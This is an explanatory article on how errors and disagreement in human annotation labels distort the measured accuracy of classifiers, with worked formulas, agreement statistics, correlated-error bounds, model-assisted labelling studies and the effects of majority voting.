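# Human annotations as ground truth: how noisy labels distort the measured accuracy of classifiers

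## How human judgments become the labels a classifier is scored against

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as comments into abusive and acceptable, or scans into those that show a tumour and those that don't. To find out how well a classifier works, its developers usually ask people to label a sample of items, settle on one label for each item, and count how often the classifier gives the same answer. Machine-learning researchers call the settled labels "ground truth" and the share of matches "accuracy". The people who supply the labels, called annotators, may be crowd workers, students or specialists. They make mistakes and disagree with one another, so some of the settled labels can be wrong, and the measured accuracy can be much higher or lower than the rate at which the classifier is actually right.

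*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that wants a language model to flag comments that break its rules. The company trains annotators on those rules, has each label the same comments independently, and treats the majority vote on each comment as the correct label. The model matches the vote 80% of the time, and management concludes that it isn't ready. The company's data scientists object that the annotators often disagreed with each other. Some of the model's misses may be on comments that nine in ten annotators thought broke the rules, and others may be on comments that split the annotators six to four. On a few, the model may have been right and the vote wrong. All of these count equally as errors in the 80% score, and nobody at the company knows how many there are of each.

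### From a concept to an accuracy figure

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that labelling is a form of measurement and that annotation teams should treat it as one. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They take a sequence of steps from the social sciences: define the concept, build an instrument for it, apply the instrument to items, then check whether the results are repeatable (reliability) and capture the concept (validity).

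The concept might be toxicity, which *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. The paper calls the labeling task inherently subjective. The instrument consists of a codebook (the written definitions and rules that annotators apply), a question and a set of permitted answers. For the 1.8 million online comments in the paper's dataset, the permitted answers were "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

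Small decisions at this stage change what the labels mean. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had annotated trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team labelled whole exchanges rather than single sentences because they expected this to raise agreement between annotators. As a result, a remark made three times in one exchange counted only once, though repetition may be what sways a jury. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They also used agreement to choose the wording of their question, testing several versions on 1,000 comments and keeping the one on which annotators agreed most.

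Wulczyn and colleagues hired annotators through a crowdsourcing platform, gave each a ten-question test, and removed anyone who scored under 70% on the test questions, which excluded roughly the worst 2%. At least ten annotators then labelled each of 115,737 comments. When an item has several labels, they have to be merged into one, usually by taking the most frequent.

Two widely used benchmarks for language understanding, SNLI and MNLI, were labeled by the same procedure. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the annotator decides whether the second must be true given the first (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 pairs for SNLI. For about a tenth of them, including the whole test set, they added four labels to the one chosen by the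 pair's author, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, did the same for MNLI's test and development items. In each benchmark, all five labels matched on only 58% of these pairs. On about 2%, no label reached three votes, and both teams left those pairs out of standard evaluations, so the items on which people disagreed most do not count toward the score. The experiments in *Lost in Inference* (2024), which tested large language models on SNLI and MNLI, also excluded them.

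In one pair on which annotators disagreed, the first sentence is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the second is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The official label is neutral, and a classifier that answers "entailment" is penalized as much as it would be on a pair where all five annotators agreed.

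An item's *correct label*, if it has one, is the label it should have under the task's definition. Usually nobody observes it. The *reference label* is the one the classifier's output is compared with, whatever its source. *True accuracy*, $A$, is the share of items on which the classifier gives the correct label, and *measured accuracy* is the share on which it matches the reference label. *Label accuracy*, $q$, is the probability that a label is correct. It can describe one annotator's labels or the result of a vote, which often has a higher $q$, though not always. The company's 80% is a measured accuracy, but management wants to know $A$ and has no estimate of $q$.

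### Why annotators disagree

Annotators sometimes make mistakes. Bowman and colleagues found random guessing in an early batch of their extra labels, deleted it, and from then on admitted only about 30 trusted people. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees mostly described honest mistakes, caused by tiredness or by scanning for keywords to judge a text's sentiment. Asking the same person the same question again later can reveal such mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Some of that inconsistency may not be carelessness, since a person can waver over an unclear item. Repeating questions this way is very rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported it.

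Other disagreements come from the item or the rules. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences about a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they describe two. Annotators have to guess which applies unless the codebook has a rule for it. However, a rule that they should always assume a single event would make "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". SNLI's designers avoided most of this problem by having both sentences describe the same photograph. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) defines ambiguity as an interaction between an item and the guidelines, so the same text can be clear under one codebook and unclear under another. Harvey and colleagues separate out items that lack the information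 needed to label them, a problem that better instructions can't fix.

Annotators sometimes understand the item and the rule but still judge differently. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites earlier research in which conservative annotators were less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic. More training could bring the two groups into agreement, but only if someone decides whose threshold counts. Whether to call this disagreement legitimate depends partly on the task. If a platform insists that its policy gives every comment one right answer, a split among annotators shows only that the comment was hard to judge.

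A three-to-two split looks the same whichever of these happened, so researchers have to go back to the annotators to tell them apart. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators relabel 500 MNLI items and write a reason for each label, then judge whether each of the 1,933 reasons was valid. Labels with a valid reason count as legitimate variation, and the rest count as errors. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, also reviewed their disagreements. They had first chosen identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement if they accepted them as equally correct. After this, agreement was at least 72% on every question, so a good part of the apparent disagreement had come from annotators choosing different correct answers. Most of the remaining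 disagreement was subjective, usually a different reading of the comment.

Harvey and colleagues describe a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as proof of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or items.

### Splitting a label into item, annotator and context

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these distinctions into a statistical model adapted from psychological testing and survey research. Annotator $i$ labels item $j$ on occasion $t$, and the label is the correct one plus three disturbances:

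$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the correct label, $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's lasting tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever was different on that occasion, such as fatigue or noise. Categories can't be added, so for categorical labels the sum is a score on a hidden scale, and a higher score means the annotator is more likely to give the correct label.

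Suppose annotators mark claims as true, false or unverifiable. "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" can mislead even careful annotators because the claim itself is tricky, and $\beta$ represents this kind of error. $\rho$ represents consistent differences between annotators, as when one with medical knowledge always correctly labels the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures and one without it always gets it wrong. If someone correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and gets it wrong the next, the error belongs to $\sigma$. Models that estimate each annotator's error rates from the labels, the best known being the Dawid-Skene model, focus on $\rho$.

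So far we have assumed that each item has one correct label. For tasks where that is doubtful, Chew and colleagues replace $\mu_j$ with $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how annotator $i$ reads item $j$. An error is then a departure from the annotator's own considered view.

They analysed the VariErr data under both definitions of an error, and the results depended heavily on the definition, even though the annotators and sentences were the same. When an error meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied mainly between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, against 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions). When it meant that annotators later rejected their own reasoning, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 between items). Ambiguous items also had about nine times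 the odds of an error under the consensus definition, but the researchers identified ambiguity from the pattern of labels, which itself produces some of that effect.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one. That seems stronger than the evidence supports, since the study had only four annotators and one task. In a further analysis of who accepted whose labels, differences between items accounted for about four times as much variance as particular pairings of annotators (0.94 against 0.23), which looks like a mixture of shared and individual truths. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for slightly more than differences between items (1.16). They also note that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut. The framework is still useful because a team using it must decide what counts as an error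 before counting errors.

### Measuring agreement

Few projects collect enough data for such an analysis. What they nearly always report is inter-annotator agreement, how often annotators give the same item the same label. *Raw agreement* is simply that percentage, and it can flatter. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two annotators checked 100 Reddit comments for personal attacks and agreed on 96. Yet Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, came to only 0.69. The following counts are made up, but they reproduce both figures:

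| | Annotator B: attack | Annotator B: no attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: attack | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Annotator A: no attack | 2 | 91 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Observed agreement $p_o$ is (5 + 91)/100 = 0.96. To find the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, suppose that each annotator keeps the same overall rate of "attack" labels but hands them out at random. Both say "attack" with probability 0.07 × 0.07, and both say "no attack" with probability 0.93 × 0.93, which adds up to 0.87. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually achieved:

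$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.69$$

Nearly all of the 96% agreement comes from comments that obviously aren't attacks. Of the nine comments that at least one annotator called an attack, the two agreed on five. If half the comments had been attacks and the annotators had still disagreed on four, with each calling two of those four attacks, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.92. Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is as well as on how carefully people work, so comparing it across datasets is risky.

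*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement instead: $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance expected if the labels were shuffled across items. For plain categories the distance is 0 or 1, and alpha for the table above is also 0.69. On an ordered scale, the distance can be smaller between neighbouring ratings than between opposite ends. Alpha also works when many annotators each label a different subset of items, which is why Wulczyn and colleagues chose it. Their Wikipedia data scored 0.45. In *Stay on Topic, Please* (2021), where three annotators judged how relevant readers' comments were to news articles, alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.66 across five outlets. SNLI scored 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and only 0.60 on the neutral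 label.

Resnick and colleagues collected agreement figures for eleven public datasets, with kappa running from 0.09 to 0.94:

| Annotators per item | Possible labels | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | kappa | 0.94 |
| 2 | 6 | kappa | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2 | kappa | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3 | kappa | about 0.78 |
| 3 | 2 | kappa | 0.67–0.82 |
| about 50 | 2 | kappa | 0.60–0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | kappa | 0.68 |
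| 3 | 2 | kappa | 0.09 |
| 30 | 5 | intraclass correlation (for numerical ratings) | 0.77 |
| 10–20 (Wulczyn and colleagues) | 5 | alpha | 0.45 |
| 5 | 5 | alpha | 0.35–0.39 |

All four datasets with two annotators per item reach about 0.78 or more, and most of the others fall below that. The pairs may more often be close colleagues who discussed the codebook, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

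There is no accepted threshold for good agreement, and Harvey and colleagues cite a review that counted 22 published statistics for measuring it. Several of their interviewees knew that high agreement doesn't imply correct labels, but teams still aimed for it because outsiders expect to see it. Annotators can agree perfectly on wrong labels. If a codebook told them to assume that both sentences in a pair describe the same event, diligent annotators would all mark Ginsburg's appointment and the sandwich as a contradiction, and every one of those labels would be wrong on any ordinary understanding of contradiction.

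## How errors in the reference labels change measured accuracy

When a reference label is wrong, a classifier's correct answer is counted as an error, and an answer that repeats the label's mistake is counted as correct. Measured accuracy can therefore be lower or higher than true accuracy, depending on how many labels are wrong and whether the classifier tends to err on the same items.

### When the errors are independent

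Take a task with two classes, and assume for now that the classifier is no more likely to err where the reference label is wrong than where it is right. The classifier matches the reference label on two groups of items. On a share $Aq$ of the items both are correct, and on a share $(1-A)(1-q)$ both are wrong. With only two classes, two wrong answers must be the same answer, so they count as a match. Measured accuracy, $M$, is the sum:

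$$M = Aq + (1-A)(1-q)$$

If 90% of the reference labels are correct, the formula gives these scores:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy at $q$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% |

If 10% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90% because it disagrees with every wrong label. Flipping a coin scores 50% on average, whatever the labels are. A classifier that is right less than half the time scores above its true accuracy, provided its mistakes are independent of the label errors.

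The formula can be rearranged as $M = (1-q) + (2q-1)A$, so label errors multiply the difference between two classifiers' accuracies by $2q-1$. When $q$ is 0.9, this factor is 0.8, and a five-point lead becomes four points. When only 80% of the labels are correct, the same lead becomes three points. The better classifier still scores higher if the test set is large enough, but a smaller lead is harder to tell from chance.

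*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, compares two text-recognition engines, each feeding four classifiers, under the original labels and under corrected ones. If the classifiers' errors were independent of the label errors, as the formula assumes, correcting the labels should have widened the accuracy gap between the engines for every classifier. It widened for one, from 4.11 points to 4.56, and narrowed for the other three, from 5.88 to 5.75, from 5.97 to 5.59 and from 8.27 to 7.86. These changes are small, but because the gap mostly narrowed, the classifiers' errors on these documents were probably not independent of the label errors.

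With more than two classes, a classifier and a reference label can both be wrong without matching. Suppose there are $K$ classes and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ incorrect ones. Then

$$M = Aq + \frac{(1-A)(1-q)}{K-1}$$

and differences shrink by the factor $(Kq-1)/(K-1)$. For ten classes and $q$ = 0.9 this is 0.89, a little milder than the 0.8 for two classes. A perfect classifier still scores 90%, and random guessing still scores 10%. Real mistakes are seldom spread so evenly. People and classifiers both confuse similar breeds of dog far more often than they confuse a dog with a truck, so their wrong answers coincide more often than this version of the formula implies.

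### Recovering true accuracy

If $q$ is known, the two-class formula can be turned round:

$$A = \frac{M + q - 1}{2q - 1}$$

If a classifier's measured accuracy is 86% against labels that are 90% correct, its corrected accuracy is (0.86 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 95%. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, studied this kind of correction under the same two assumptions, that the mislabelling rate is known and that errors are independent. They asked whether cheap, imperfect labels could replace expensive ones, and calculated how many imperfectly labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item. They found that this number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

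The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. An accuracy estimate from $n$ perfectly labelled items has variance $A(1-A)/n$. With imperfect labels, the measured accuracy has variance $M(1-M)/n$, and dividing by $2q-1$ to correct it multiplies that variance by $1/(2q-1)^2$. One perfect label is therefore worth

$$\frac{M(1-M)}{(2q-1)^2\,A(1-A)}$$

imperfect ones. With $q$ = 0.9, this comes to about 1.9 for a classifier that is 80% accurate and about 4 for one that is 95% accurate. At 99% it is about 15, because the classifier's few errors are then hard to find among the many label errors. A team testing a 95% accurate classifier would save money with the cheaper labels if a perfect label cost more than four times as much, provided that both assumptions held.

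The corrected accuracy is also sensitive to errors in $q$. If the labels in the example were 88% correct instead of 90%, the measured 86% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 97%, and if they were 92% correct, to about 93%. Teams usually estimate $q$ by having experts check a sample of labels. With a sample of 200, sampling error in $q$ alone gives the corrected accuracy a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and enlarging the test set doesn't reduce it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, make the same point in a more general setting. They add that when the annotators' reliability is unknown, one label per item is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy.

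Choi and colleagues consider people who look at a model's answers and mark each one right or wrong. These reviewers can make two kinds of mistake at different rates. If they accept a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, then

$$M = sA + f(1-A)$$

and the correction becomes $A = (M-f)/(s-f)$. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of right answers but also let through 20% of wrong ones, perhaps because a fluent wrong answer is easy to wave past. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 65%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores about 91%. At a true accuracy of 80% the two kinds of mistake cancel and the model scores exactly 80%. The direction of the distortion can therefore change with the quality of the model, even though the reviewers' habits stay the same.

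*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) reviews the field and finds much less research on testing classifiers with faulty labels than on training them with such labels.

### Rare classes

Accuracy can look healthy while the labels for a rare class are in poor shape. Imagine 1,000 comments, 50 of which are abusive. The annotators miss 20% of the abusive comments, which is 10 of them, and wrongly mark 2% of the other 950 as abusive, which is 19. A perfect classifier scored against these labels gets the following results:

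| | Reference label: abusive | Reference label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: abusive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Classifier: acceptable | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The classifier's measured accuracy is 97.1%, the share of labels that are correct, and few people would worry about it. *Precision*, the share of flagged comments that are labelled abusive, is 40/50 = 0.80. *Recall*, the share of comments labelled abusive that the classifier flagged, is 40/59 = 0.68. Their harmonic mean, the *F1 score*, is 0.73. From the recall, a reader would conclude that the classifier misses about a third of the abuse, when it misses none. Accuracy also does little to distinguish classifiers here, since a program that called every comment acceptable would score 94.1%.

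Most of the drop in measured recall comes from the 2% error rate on acceptable comments, because there are nineteen times as many acceptable comments as abusive ones. The effect grows as the class gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in a thousand breaks a platform's rules. The labels come from a language model, which catches 90% of the violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of everything else as violations. In a million items, that yields 900 true detections and 999 false ones, so the platform would estimate that violations are 90% more common than they are. A perfect classifier tested on those labels would have a measured accuracy of 99.9% and a measured recall of 0.47.

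A single figure for label accuracy is therefore of little help when one class is rare. The labels in the abuse example are 97.1% correct overall, but 19 of the 59 "abusive" labels are wrong.

### How far the score can be off

Without independence, the formula no longer holds, but there is still a limit to how far measured accuracy can stray. Where a reference label is correct, the classifier matches it exactly when the classifier is also correct, so these items add the same amount to measured accuracy as to true accuracy. Any difference must come from the items whose reference label is wrong, and those make up a share $1-q$ of the total. Therefore

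$$|M - A| \le 1 - q$$

This holds for any number of classes and any pattern of errors. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds for cases where the classifier and annotator are not independent.

A single measured accuracy can be compatible with a wide range of true accuracies. Resnick and colleagues take a classifier that scores 90% against labels that are 90% correct. In a set of 100 items, 10 labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would match only the 90 correct labels, so it would score 90%. A classifier that repeated all 10 wrong labels and made 10 mistakes elsewhere would also score 90%, though it would be right on only 80 items. The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Better knowledge of the annotators' error rates wouldn't be enough to determine it, because it also depends on how often the classifier makes the same errors as the annotators.

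With two classes, the effect of erring together can be written down exactly. If $b$ is the share of items on which the classifier and the reference label are both wrong, then

$$M = A + q - 1 + 2b$$

If the classifier's errors and the label errors are independent, the share of items on which both are wrong is $b = (1-A)(1-q)$. With $A$ and $q$ fixed, each percentage point added to $b$ raises measured accuracy by two points, because it removes one point of mismatches where only the classifier is wrong and one point where only the label is wrong.

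Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated how much difference this makes. In one of the scenarios, 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, the classifier is right on 80% of each class, and the reference labels are right on 90% of each class. The same classifier gets very different scores depending on where the label errors fall:

| | Scored against correct labels | Independent errors | Classifier repeats every label error |
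|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Foody also tried a no-skill classifier, right half the time on each class, against labels of which 30% were wrong. When the classifier repeated all of the wrong labels, its measured accuracy would have been 80%. Its Matthews correlation coefficient reached 0.65, although guessing scores 0 on this measure. Some researchers recommend the coefficient because it is supposed to be high only for classifiers that do well on both classes. The last column of the table and the no-skill example are both extreme cases, since few classifiers repeat every label error. Real scores will usually fall between the columns.

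A perfect classifier scores $q$, but a classifier that repeats wrong labels can score higher. Suppose a classifier scores 97% against labels that are 90% correct. It disagreed with only 3% of the labels although 10% were wrong, so it must have repeated wrong labels on at least 7% of the items. Its true accuracy is therefore at most 93%, and the bound above puts it at 87% or more. Applying the independence correction to the same score gives an impossible 109%, a sign that the independence assumption has failed. Above $q$, a higher score is evidence of more repeated wrong labels, and a classifier that matched every label would be right 90% of the time. Some language models do reproduce wrong answers from the keys of public benchmarks.

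A score below $q$ gives no such warning, and correcting it can make the estimate less accurate. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several correction methods from medical statistics on simulated data in which a test and its reference tended to err together, and all of them performed poorly. In one scenario, the test was right 80% of the time, the reference was right 90% of the time, and their errors were moderately correlated (a covariance of 0.05, which makes both wrong on 7% of cases instead of 2%). Measured accuracy is then 84%. Correcting it as though the errors were independent gives 92.5%, which increases the error from 4 points to 12.5.

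Not all of the medical literature supports this. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of methods that estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests at once, concluded that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as flawless. Those methods compare several tests, whereas the simple correction uses only one score and an assumed $q$. For a classifier scored against a single set of labels, reporting the range of possible values seems safer than reporting only a corrected figure.

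The range needn't be as wide as in Resnick and colleagues' example. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the tightest possible bounds on how often a medical test misses the sick and wrongly flags the healthy, without assuming anything about how its errors relate to those of the reference test. It applies the method to a widely used rapid test for COVID-19, which the manufacturer had compared with laboratory PCR tests. Against PCR, the rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. If PCR itself misses 10% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test truly missed between 20% and 23.9%, more than the apparent 15.4%. The range is narrow because the rapid test was rarely positive when PCR was negative, so it can't have caught many of the infections that PCR missed. Readers can do this kind of calculation when a team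 publishes the full table of classifier answers against reference labels, together with error rates for each class.

### Where shared errors come from

Training can lead a classifier to make the same errors as the reference labels, mainly when those errors are systematic. Developers commonly split one labelled dataset into training and test sets, so the same annotators, working from the same codebook, label both. If those annotators consistently mark sarcasm as abuse, a classifier can learn to do so too, and those mistakes will be scored as correct. Haphazard slips have no pattern to learn. Cormack and Kołcz reported in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from email users or outside adjudicators contained more errors than the output of the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source. Those filters had evidently not copied all the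 mistakes in their training data.

Difficulty is another source, even when the classifier and the annotators have no contact. Suppose both are always right on the clearest 80% of items and both guess on the remaining 20%, so that each is 90% accurate. They match on all the clear items and on half of the unclear ones, so measured accuracy is 90%, which is correct. The independence correction would wrongly raise it to 100%. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the departure from the independence formula depends on the covariance, across items, between the classifier's chance of being right and the label's chance of being wrong. The result holds for any number of classes, provided that wrong labels are spread evenly over the incorrect classes. When the classifier does worst where the labels are worst, measured accuracy is higher than the formula predicts. Most tasks probably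 have some items that are hard for both, such as blurred photographs or comments that make sense only in context.

A third source is evidence that the annotators and the program share. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference labels came from people reading the same images the program received. Ordinary dental X-rays miss much of the disease. In a study of human cadavers that used tissue examination as the reference, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the diseased roots, and a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. If an X-ray doesn't show a lesion, the program and the dentist will both miss it, and the program's answer will be scored as correct.

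Alkhattab and Bokhary found one family of commercial programs that researchers had tested against both human readings of X-rays and three-dimensional scans. When the reference was an expert and a trainee reading the same 20 X-rays, it detected 92.3% of the lesions. When the reference was the scans, read by two specialists who did not see the program's results, it detected 47.9%, and clinicians detected 65.3%. The two studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the change of reference may account for only part of the gap. Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate what would follow if a program imitated its human readers. If those readers find 27% of the disease, a program with a reported detection rate of 90% would find about 26%. No one knows whether any real program imitates its readers in this way. A program that detected signs of disease they miss would find more, but a test against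 their labels would count those extra detections as errors.

Hiding the program's output from the readers wouldn't reveal what both missed, since the readers would still be looking at the same X-ray. Only a reference based on other information, such as a scan or a tissue sample, can do that. Many text tasks have no such reference, because the text is the only information available.

### Labels made with a model's help

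Hiding the output does matter when annotators would otherwise see a model's suggestions. Language models now commonly propose labels for people to review, which is meant to save time without giving up human judgment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations to test how this affects the labels and the scores of models tested on them.

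The texts were excerpts from recorded community conversations, 200 from New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic and 200 from Boston about local concerns before a mayoral election. Annotators chose which labels from a codebook applied to each excerpt. The New York codebook had 20 specific labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Each person took part in only one condition.

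For the New York excerpts, a control group worked without help, and three groups saw labels proposed by GPT-4. One saw them as a list of "suggested tags", one as a list that named AI as the source, and one as highlights already on the screen. A fifth group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers repeated the control and GPT-4 "suggested tags" conditions on the Boston excerpts.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators of the New York excerpts averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though those with suggestions also answered an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. About 12% of answers to the comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions, so there is no sign that people had stopped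 reading.

But the annotators accepted most of the labels GPT-4 suggested. Without help, the majority vote on the New York excerpts included about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With the suggestions on screen, that rose to between 81% and 87%. The share of suggested labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and was highest in the group that saw the suggestions already highlighted. A team that judged its labels by inter-annotator agreement would have taken this increase as a sign of better work.

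Schroeder and colleagues then used the New York labels to score the models themselves:

| Model | F1 against unassisted annotators | F1 against annotators who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

These are averages over the 20 labels. The models' answers were the same in both columns, and only the reference labels changed. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. For another, about life after the pandemic, it stayed at 0.81, perhaps because the annotators' unassisted labels already matched the model's. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about New Yorkers. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unassisted labels, with 4 excerpts, but had 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's list.

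Some of the rise may be real, because GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. The task is subjective, the unassisted annotators often disagreed, and the experiment had no independent set of correct labels, so the results can't show how much of the rise came from this and how much from annotators deferring to the model. But 0.79 is not a fair measure of the model's accuracy, because its own answers influenced the labels it was scored against. The annotators were also crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might resist the model's answers more.

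Testing a different model from the one that made the suggestions may not be enough to fix this problem. Llama's F1 was 0.62 when scored against GPT-4's labels, but 0.44 against human labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) gives reasons to expect this. Language models learn from much the same text, and some learn from the output of others, so their errors can depend on one another to an unknown degree. The paper therefore does not assume that errors are independent, and derives only bounds.

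A simpler precaution is to have annotators make their own judgments before they see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what people's remarks reveal about them, used this order. In several cases the model had identified something the annotators had missed, such as that the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested the speaker was a vegetarian. The labels could then be corrected without losing the record of what people had decided on their own.

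## What majority voting does to scores and rankings

If a classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, its measured accuracy gets closer to its true accuracy as the labels improve. The usual way to improve labels is to have several people label each item and take the most frequent answer. This works well only if annotators tend to make mistakes on different items. The money spent on extra labels could instead pay for labelling more items, which is usually more useful to a team that only wants to know which of two classifiers is better.

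### How often a vote is correct

Suppose there are two classes, and each of $m$ annotators labels an item correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. If $m$ is odd, there are no ties, and the vote is correct when more than half of the annotators are. The probability of that is

$$q_m = \sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{m-j}$$

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A vote of five is right 94.2% of the time, and a vote of seven is right 96.7% of the time. Voting helps less when the annotators are weaker. If each is right 60% of the time, a vote of five is right only 68% of the time. When each annotator is right less than half the time, voting makes the labels less accurate. If each is right 20% of the time, a vote of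 five is right 6% of the time.

The formula assumes that all annotators are equally accurate. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, note that ordinary voting gives a careless annotator's label the same weight as a diligent one's. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, their majority vote is right about 85% of the time, which is worse than using the first annotator alone. Li and Yu study votes that give better annotators more weight, but this requires estimating each annotator's accuracy.

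Differences between items matter more. In each column below, a single annotator is right 80% of the time on average, but the columns differ in how the errors are spread over the items:

| | Every item: $q$ = 0.8 | 80% of items: 0.875; 20%: 0.5 | 80% of items: 0.95; 20%: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Vote of three | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.815 |
| Vote of five | 0.942 | 0.887 | 0.811 |
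| Very large vote | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Cohen's kappa between two annotators | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

In the middle column, annotators can only guess on a fifth of the items, so adding more annotators leaves those labels no better than a coin flip. In the last column, a fifth of the items mislead most people, perhaps because they are sarcastic comments that read as sincere. Voting makes the labels on the other items almost perfect, but with five annotators it cuts label accuracy on the misleading items from 20% to 6%, because the majority is nearly always wrong. The two effects almost cancel. Five annotators give slightly worse labels than three, and a very large panel would be no better than one person.

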